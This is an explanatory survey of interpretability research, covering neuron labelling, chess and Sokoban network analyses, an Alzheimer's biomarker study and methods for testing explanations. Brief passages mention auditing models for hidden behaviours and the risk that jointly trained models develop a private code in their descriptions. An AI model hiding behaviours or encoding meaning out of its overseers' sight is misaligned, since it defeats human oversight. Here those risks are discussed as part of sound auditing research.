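AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

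| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Another model predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulated activations replace the real ones after ablation | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored |
| A model writes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. Given only the explanation that a neuron responds to text about Colorado, a model can reject a cake recipe. Distinguishing text about Colorado from text about Utah would be a harder test, and more relevant to studying a narrow domain.

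The 73% is more informative. It resembles the simulation step from 2023, but measures the effect on the model instead of a correlation. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement would undo 0.008 of that. Activations predicted from the description alone would then undo about 0.006. The figure applies where the neuron is strongly active, and the description is less informative about the rest of the neuron's range.

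### Other evidence about neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In January, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. They used this to trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which avoids the reconstruction error that a second network would introduce.

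Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in November by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. Most automated descriptions cover the inputs that make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing obvious in common, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

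Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron that contributes one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another would still pass this test.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether facts are interpretable when a model spreads them over many neurons. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which fits the older view that facts are distributed. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Explaining how a model recalls a fact may therefore require examining many neurons, most of them understandable.

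In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. As with dictionary features, a simple classifier is hard to beat where labelled examples exist, but neurons come with the model and need no training or labels.

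### Describing an activation in words

A neuron's label summarises what that neuron does across many texts. A *natural language autoencoder*, a method Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes the activations at one point in a single text. One language model turns the activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the original information the description must contain. The description serves the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder's short list of active features, but nobody has to label it afterwards.

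Anthropic tried the method in an auditing test, where an investigator has to find something that researchers have hidden in a model's behaviour. The investigator reportedly succeeded 12% of the time with the method and under 3% without it, so the method helped, but the investigator still failed in most attempts.

A description can allow good reconstruction and still be false when read in the ordinary way. Because the two models learn together, they could develop a private code in which, for example, a mention of the weather stands for something else. The first model might also add plausible details that don't affect the reconstruction. A researcher can check for both problems by editing the text. If paraphrasing the description ruins the reconstruction, the models are relying on its wording. If deleting a claim changes nothing, the claim may have no basis in the activations.

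### AI agents as researchers

For labelling, an AI system only has to read examples and write a sentence. The agents in Goodfire's study also ran experiments on a neuron before describing it. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for a task in two ways, with a simple similarity search and with a Claude agent. The agent used the passages that activated the neurons most, their automated descriptions and the words they add to the output. Cammarata's programme depends on agents because he wants to test explanations with experiments on a scale that only agents could manage.

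The results so far are good for small tasks that are repeated thousands of times and are easy to score automatically. They measure the quality of the agents' descriptions, but not whether an agent can decide which behaviour is worth explaining or notice that an experiment tested the wrong thing.

The history of these neurons suggests that the second skill is important. One tool reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated jobs. Cammarata looked into them and found that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool had missed because it only looked at the preceding text. Thousands of agents using the same tool would have made the same mistake. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review*, as relayed by Head Topics, that he saw the V shape in about five seconds, after he had studied the model for thousands of hours without asking what cats and cars had in common.

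## Explaining networks that are expert in one field

Cammarata could describe the cat-and-car neuron in two words because "V shape" was already an ordinary phrase. A network that plays chess better than any person may depend on something nobody has named. But narrow fields also have advantages for this research. In a board game, for example, the input is small and regular, and researchers can use a strong program to check claims about the best move.

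### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to try out lines of play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the network had still learned to represent ideas that chess players would recognise.

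The researchers needed these concepts in a form that a computer could calculate. Some came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written scores for things like material, king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin. For each concept, they trained linear probes on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty made the probes use only a few of them. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board position and others to predict random numbers.

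Many concepts were easy to find. In the trained network, a probe on the tenth layer explained over 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer, so the network must compute some consequences of the next move even without the search procedure. But probes for several pawn concepts did badly at every layer. Other probes, such as the one for threats, did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones, so a researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed the concept.

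Some of the probes' mistakes were also informative. In the 12 positions where the probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could always capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can leave out such captures because its search handles them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for more of them.

Before seeing the other results, former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He concluded that the network first learned the value of the pieces and then got better at king safety. The researchers found the same order when they used human concepts to predict the network's evaluations.

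McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation, so the network may not use a concept even if a probe can find it. Some of the network's preferences also vary between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four trained networks strongly preferred one reply for Black and the other two strongly preferred another, though both replies are sound in chess theory.

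### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went beyond correlational evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with its search switched off. The remaining network has 109 million weights, about as many as GPT-2 small, and is still rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can examine the information it stores at each square.

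The team started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They removed the ones a weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and the ones Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of the remaining puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela computes this sequence in advance, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

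The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. The next table shows how large the effects would be for a move that Leela had given a probability of 50%.

| Intervention | Probability of the right move afterwards |
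|---|---|
| Patch the square where the third move lands, in layer 10 | 13% on average |
| Patch the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change | 37% on average |
| Switch off one attention weight, which links the landing squares of the first and third moves | 18% or less in over a tenth of puzzles |
| Stop certain heads from using information at the third move's landing square | 18% or less in 60% of puzzles |

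The single attention weight is one of about 1.5 million. The heads in the last row each attend along the lines on which a particular piece moves. The researchers found 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks, and blocked only those for the piece that makes the third move. They also trained a probe that identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, while a probe on an untrained copy of the network did so 15% of the time.

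All the experiments together took about a day on a fast graphics processor. Much of the human work went into building the tools, choosing suitable puzzles and noticing the important attention head.

Jenner and colleagues do not know the exact algorithm the network uses, and they chose positions where look-ahead was likely. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the final puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

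Two later papers examined the same behaviour. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead failed there or something else overrode it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. Researchers who find a mechanism therefore still have to establish when it determines the output.

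### How a Sokoban network plans

The most detailed explanation is of a network that plays a simpler game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network stores its working state in 96 *channels*, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the board.

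The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 of them store planned routes. Suppose a box has to move down twice and then right twice. A "down" channel is then active at the two squares where the box should go down, and a "right" channel at the two squares where it should go right. The network builds such a route as follows:

1. It activates route channels near the boxes and the targets.
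2. It extends each route a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it cannot continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations that stop the extension. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another can develop.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

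Other channels then extract the next move from the finished route.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the route channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing a random 37 of these channels reduced it by 41%, while erasing the 37 channels that do not store routes reduced it by 11%. The team also edited channels to make the player choose a different move. This worked 86% of the time for channels that store a box's route and 53% of the time for channels that store the player's own route, which matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

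To test the algorithm itself, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. They also found that the network outputs whichever route connects first, not necessarily the shortest, and used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

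The explanation is still partial, because the researchers could not label 21 of the channels and their labels predict activations only roughly. Predictions based on features of the level and future moves had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activations for box routes, and 0.48 for channels that combine several directions. The team considers these figures lower bounds because the predictions came from a simple linear formula. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately.

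This was at least the fourth paper on this type of network. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a 2019 paper introduced the design and argued from the network's behaviour that it plans. Papers in 2024 and 2025 used linear probes to find the plans in its activations. The next table compares the three games programs and counts only the papers discussed here, including the study of grandmasters below.

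| Network | What researchers have explained | What they have not explained | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Which human concepts its activations contain and when they appear in training | How it combines them to choose a move | 2 |
| Leela | Where information about later moves is stored in difficult puzzles, and part of how it affects the first move | The full algorithm, and play in quiet positions | 3 |
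| Sokoban network | How it represents, extends and abandons routes | 21 of 96 channels, and exact activations | 4 |

The Sokoban network was easier to explain partly because computer scientists already had terms, such as "backtracking", for the steps researchers found in it. Explaining a chess network becomes harder when it uses concepts that even the best players don't have.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

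Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not already have. They could not train probes in the usual way, since nobody could label examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's own choices as labels. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v that satisfied this condition at every step t:

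v · (activations at step t of the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations at step t of the rejected line)

Among the lists that meet the condition, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which favours concepts that use few activations. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the method also needs a minimum gap between the two sides.) Suppose a layer had only three activations:

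| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4, 1, 3 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Step 2 | 5, 2, 4 | 5, 1, 2 |

Only the third activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so it would get all the weight. The researchers reversed the condition for some concepts, because a plan can also be good for what it avoids.

This produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless. To remove those that could not be taught, the team used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating each concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

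A second filter removed concepts that activations from human games could describe just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games. It rejected 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters then took part in a study with three phases. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

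| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from easier puzzles or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style, rather than from learning the particular concepts.

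In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and planned to retreat to e3 afterwards. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king and makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster chose the simpler-looking move of going straight to e3. They solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. With another concept, gaining space by giving up material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

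### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, an unexpected signal can be valuable in itself. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a 7-billion-weight model called Pleiades on human DNA and on *methylation*, chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes. The training data include cell-free DNA, short fragments that circulate in the blood. Prima Mente's preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, reports high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

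Prima Mente wanted to know which signals the model used. Goodfire, which did the analysis, said Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possibilities before it could test particular biomarkers in the laboratory and move towards regulatory approval.

In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, probes showed that the model's last layer contained accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length, but less about where in the genome it came from. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how much each learned feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

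They also examined how the model represents fragment length. As fragments get longer, the model's activations trace a U-shaped curve, and the team thinks the curve's shape may show which lengths the model represents most precisely. One length they single out is 167 base pairs, about the amount of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools in a cell, plus a short linking piece. The write-up is inconsistent about the curvature at 167, describing it as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

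The most useful test was run without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were most consistently informative in data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They used these 11 to build a simple classifier, which they tested on 25 people from a separate study. They built other classifiers in the same way from previously reported signals. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

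| Signals used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the signals is uncertain. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, so it does not seem to detect neurodegenerative disease in general.

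This test is good evidence about the biomarker but weaker evidence about the model. Fragment length could predict Alzheimer's in new patients even if Pleiades did not use it, so the claim that Pleiades relies on length depends on the estimates from inside the model. Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease, and says tests on larger groups are under way. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

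Goodfire has also worked on predicting which changes in a person's DNA cause disease. Its *Life Sciences* page advertises a database of interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public collection of human genetic variants, and claims state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 of them. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and high accuracy would not show that the accompanying explanations are correct.

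### When nobody has a word for it

Cancer researchers were already measuring fragment length to look for tumours, so Goodfire only had to discover that it might matter for Alzheimer's. Anyone with the sequencing data could then measure it without running Pleiades, which made the separate test possible.

Schut and colleagues had no such measure for their chess concepts. To find out whether a new position contains one, a researcher has to run AlphaZero and apply the list of weights. They note that communicating such knowledge "may require new language", and they avoided the problem by teaching grandmasters with examples, so nobody had to write down a rule.

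The researchers tried to put the concepts into words, describing the one behind the bishop move as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with some tactical elements. They also measured how it related to known concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. The description is probably accurate, but it also fits a great deal of good chess, so a strong player who had read only the description could not use it to predict AlphaZero's move. Even a correct label can be nearly useless if the existing vocabulary is too coarse.

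Sometimes a network uses concepts that people already have words for, but gives them different priorities. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often does this. Human players learn early to bring the king to safety, for example, while AlphaZero may leave it in the centre to gain space elsewhere. To explain such choices, researchers need a rule for when one consideration outweighs another, which may be harder to state than a new concept.

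It is also hard to tell whether a word is missing. When a probe for a human concept fails, the network may not represent the concept, or it may represent it in a form the probe cannot read. For concepts that involve judgement, such as threats, McGrath and colleagues add that the network may detect the same threats as Stockfish but rate their seriousness differently. Similarly, the 21 unlabelled channels in the Sokoban network might do something nobody has thought of, or they might do very little.

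Much of the work is easier in a narrow domain such as chess, where researchers can generate labelled positions automatically and check moves with an engine. Judging the explanations is harder and more expensive when the network is superhuman, because few people can do it. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting repeats, because each puzzle took a long time to analyse.

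Anyone who commissions such work should therefore budget for both experts in the field and interpretability researchers. One way to test an explanation, even before anyone can word it well, is to check whether experts who have studied it predict the network's answers on new cases better than experts who have not.

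## Checking whether an explanation is correct

Helping experts predict a network's answers is a useful test of an explanation, but an explanation that gets the internal steps wrong can also pass it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, clock and pizza networks can use different steps to get the same answer to every sum.

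The usual checks, from the least strict to the most strict, are:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new cases | The explanation captures a real pattern in the behaviour | Whether the network follows the steps described |
| Ablate everything that should be irrelevant | The remaining parts are enough, under that method of ablation | What those parts compute |
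| Replace the mechanism with its description | The described steps can do the work inside the network | Whether a different description would do as well |
| Prove a bound on performance | Performance on the stated inputs cannot be below the bound | Other inputs, and any behaviour the bound does not measure |

### Predicting new cases

Researchers should test an explanation on cases they did not use to build it, including some that a rival explanation would predict incorrectly. For example, the label "cats and cars" wrongly predicted that one neuron would not respond to pool tables.

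Automated scores for feature labels are also tests of prediction. One way to check such a score is to calculate it for an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights. As a control, they also used trained models in which each token's embedding was replaced with new random noise every time the token appeared.

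The researchers sampled 100 features from each dictionary and had a language model label each one. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Standard measures of reconstruction quality were also similar for trained and random networks in many settings.

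A random network still responds to the same token in a consistent way, so a dictionary can contain an easily labeled feature for the word "Paris" even if the network contains no information about France. The researchers also measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, while in random networks they stayed simple at every depth. The standard scores had not shown this difference.

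So a high average score does not show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. Features from trained networks may still be meaningful, since the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Anyone who offers label scores as evidence should report the same scores for a randomised copy of the network, which requires training a second dictionary.

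### Ablating what should be irrelevant

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names kept 87% of the model's logit difference when they ablated the heads outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test on the same circuit with small changes to the method:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
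| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole parts | Substantially higher |
| Substitute activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over a larger set of sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

The last change is only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 4.5 / 5, or 90%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%.

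Wang and colleagues described the circuit as specific connections at specific positions. The version of the test that best matched this description gave a median score well above 100%. A faithful circuit should behave like the model rather than outperform it, so this is no better than a score of 87%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many sentences on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

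Miller and colleagues argue that the method of ablation helps define the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Substituting activations from another input preserves that information, so the connection looks irrelevant, but setting the activations to zero destroys it, so the connection looks essential.

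Both answers are right because the two methods test for different things. In the sentences about two names, ablation with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while ablation with averages tests only for the choice between the names. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method, so the studies' scores are not comparable. Whoever commissions an explanation should choose the method before seeing any scores, and ask for the spread of scores across inputs as well as the average.

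The choice of ablation method also affects tests of automated circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues compared three search algorithms on compiled transformers, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. But the reference circuits were based on replacing activations with zeros, while the algorithms replaced them with activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, and tested connections between parts rather than whole parts, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

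Ablation can also miss important parts because other parts compensate for their removal, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 1.8 when it is removed. The difference falls by only 0.2, so the head looks unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and others (2023), separate from the chess study, that found such backup behaviour in large language models.

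To detect backups, researchers can measure how much each part contributes directly to the output before ablating anything. A part with a large direct contribution but a small effect when ablated may have a backup. Two parts of Chinchilla showed this pattern in the multiple-choice study. Researchers can also ablate suspected backups together with the part they replace, but there are soon too many possible groups to test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, tests each path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues say this method is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they left it out of their experiments.

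### Replacing the mechanism with its description

Passing an ablation test shows which parts are enough for the behaviour, but not what they do. To check what they do, researchers can replace a mechanism with its description. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons in the modular addition network with formulas, and the loss hardly changed.

Most explanations of larger networks are not precise enough to substitute directly. Researchers can instead change one step in the network and the matching step in the description, then see whether the outputs still agree. Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is:

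XOR = (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

For the inputs 1 and 1, OR and AND are both 1, so the answer is 0. For 1 and 0, OR is 1 and AND is 0, so the answer is 1. Suppose a researcher thinks a particular neuron computes AND. They run the network on 1 and 1, but replace that neuron's activation with its value from the run on 1 and 0. According to the description, OR is still 1 and AND is now 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1. If it does, and every other swap also gives the predicted result, the description passes.

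### Several explanations that all pass

XOR can be computed through different sets of intermediate steps, one of which is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests could tell apart explanations that differ in this way. They trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to try every circuit.

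Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation to each neuron. That makes 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched either one in every swap test. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

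The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one, because several were equally simple. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong interpretation, and a circuit passed if its final answers were right, even if its exact scores differed from the network's. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 circuits that passed in its last few layers alone.

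Someone who wants to predict or steer the network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but someone who wants to claim that the network uses a particular algorithm must also test alternative explanations. A contract for such work could require the researchers to name at least one rival explanation and show an experiment for which the two predict different results.

### A patch that creates its own effect

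Researchers cannot test every place in a large network where a step of an algorithm might happen, so they sometimes use training to search for a direction in the activations that changes the output as expected when patched. Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can find a direction that the network does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three units in the middle:

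units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but its value is always zero. The three units have values (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (3, 0, 3) for an input of 3.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The sum of these units is 1 in the first run and 3 in the second, so the patch adds 1 to each. The units become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The patch works perfectly, although it doesn't change unit 3, which carries the signal. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone would not have changed the output.

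The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and searched for a direction that encoded this order. They searched in the eighth layer's MLP, which had seemed unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream, which was known to carry the signal. In the next table, a 100% reduction means that, on average, the model no longer preferred the right name.

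| What they copied from the other sentence | Reduction in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP | −8% |
| The direction they found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The direction they found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot directly affect later layers | 127.5% |

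Copying one direction inside the MLP had a large effect, even though copying the whole MLP did not help. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed from the direction a component that could not influence the output by itself. A direction that carried the signal should have kept its effect, as the one in the residual stream did. Both comparisons need only a few extra runs, so anyone who claims to have found a meaningful direction should report them.

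Alternatively, the MLP may contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because similar pairs would then have to exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model. According to Méloux and colleagues, the developers of the search method replied that the direction can still help people predict and control the model, even if it is not part of the normal mechanism. That is a fair defence of the direction as a tool, but it does not make the direction an explanation of what the model does when nobody intervenes.

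### Proving a bound on performance

All the checks so far use a sample of inputs or interventions, so they can miss exceptions. A proof covers every input in the domain. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them, but this soon takes too much computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an explanation to shorten the proof. A good explanation should make it possible to skip most of the computation and still guarantee an accuracy close to the network's true accuracy.

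The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the ones it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the sequence 50, 54, 52, 53, the head therefore gives about 72% of its attention to 54, 21% to 53, 6% to 52 and under 1% to 50, and the network answers 54.

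There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that use different amounts of the explanation:

| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

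The cubic proof checks only simple sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For example, the mathematics of attention implies that the network must be right on 20, 60, 35, 41 if it is right on every simple sequence that combines 60 and a final 41 with either 20 or 35, such as 20, 60, 20, 41. Using this fact about the network's structure makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points.

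The sub-cubic proof saves more work by considering parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about each. Suppose two parts affect the lead of the right answer. On one input they contribute 5 and −1, and on another they contribute 1 and 3, so the lead is 4 both times. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part adds 1 and −1 to get a lead of 0, so it can't guarantee that either answer is right, although the network is right on both inputs.

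A better explanation reduces this loss. Gross and colleagues knew that some quantities in the network hardly vary, so they treated each one as a constant plus a small remainder. Without this step, the guarantee in the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation. They also found that guarantees were generally tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

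*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Wu and colleagues used the method to compare explanations of group composition. A loose bound is harder to interpret than a tight one, because the problem may be in the explanation or in how someone turned it into a proof.

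The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows quickly with the size of the task. By the paper's formulas, asking for the largest of five numbers instead of four would make the brute-force proof about 80 times longer, but the cubic proof only about 1.6 times longer. The obstacle in larger networks is unexplained noise. When Gross and colleagues approximated several sets of weights separately, each approximation had only a small error. But the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way, so its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was useless.

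One proposal is to give up worst-case guarantees and instead estimate what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center does this in its standard for its AlgZoo networks. Nobody has yet used compact proofs on anything close to a commercial language model, so a buyer who needs a guarantee for one cannot yet get it from this method.

### Running the code behind a published explanation

All these checks assume that the researchers did what their report describes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for 30 pieces of interpretability research by examining and running the code. Twenty were by AI agents: ten replications of known results and ten investigations of open questions. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

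Human experts and an AI evaluator built on Claude Code used the same checklists. They asked whether the conclusions matched the results, whether the code ran and gave the same results again, and whether the findings held for a new model or new data. The evaluation took this long on average:

| Research | Human expert | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent repeats a known result | 1.0 hour | Usually under 30 minutes |
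| AI agent investigates an open question | 2.3 hours | Usually under 30 minutes |
| Published human project | 3.35 hours | About 1 hour |

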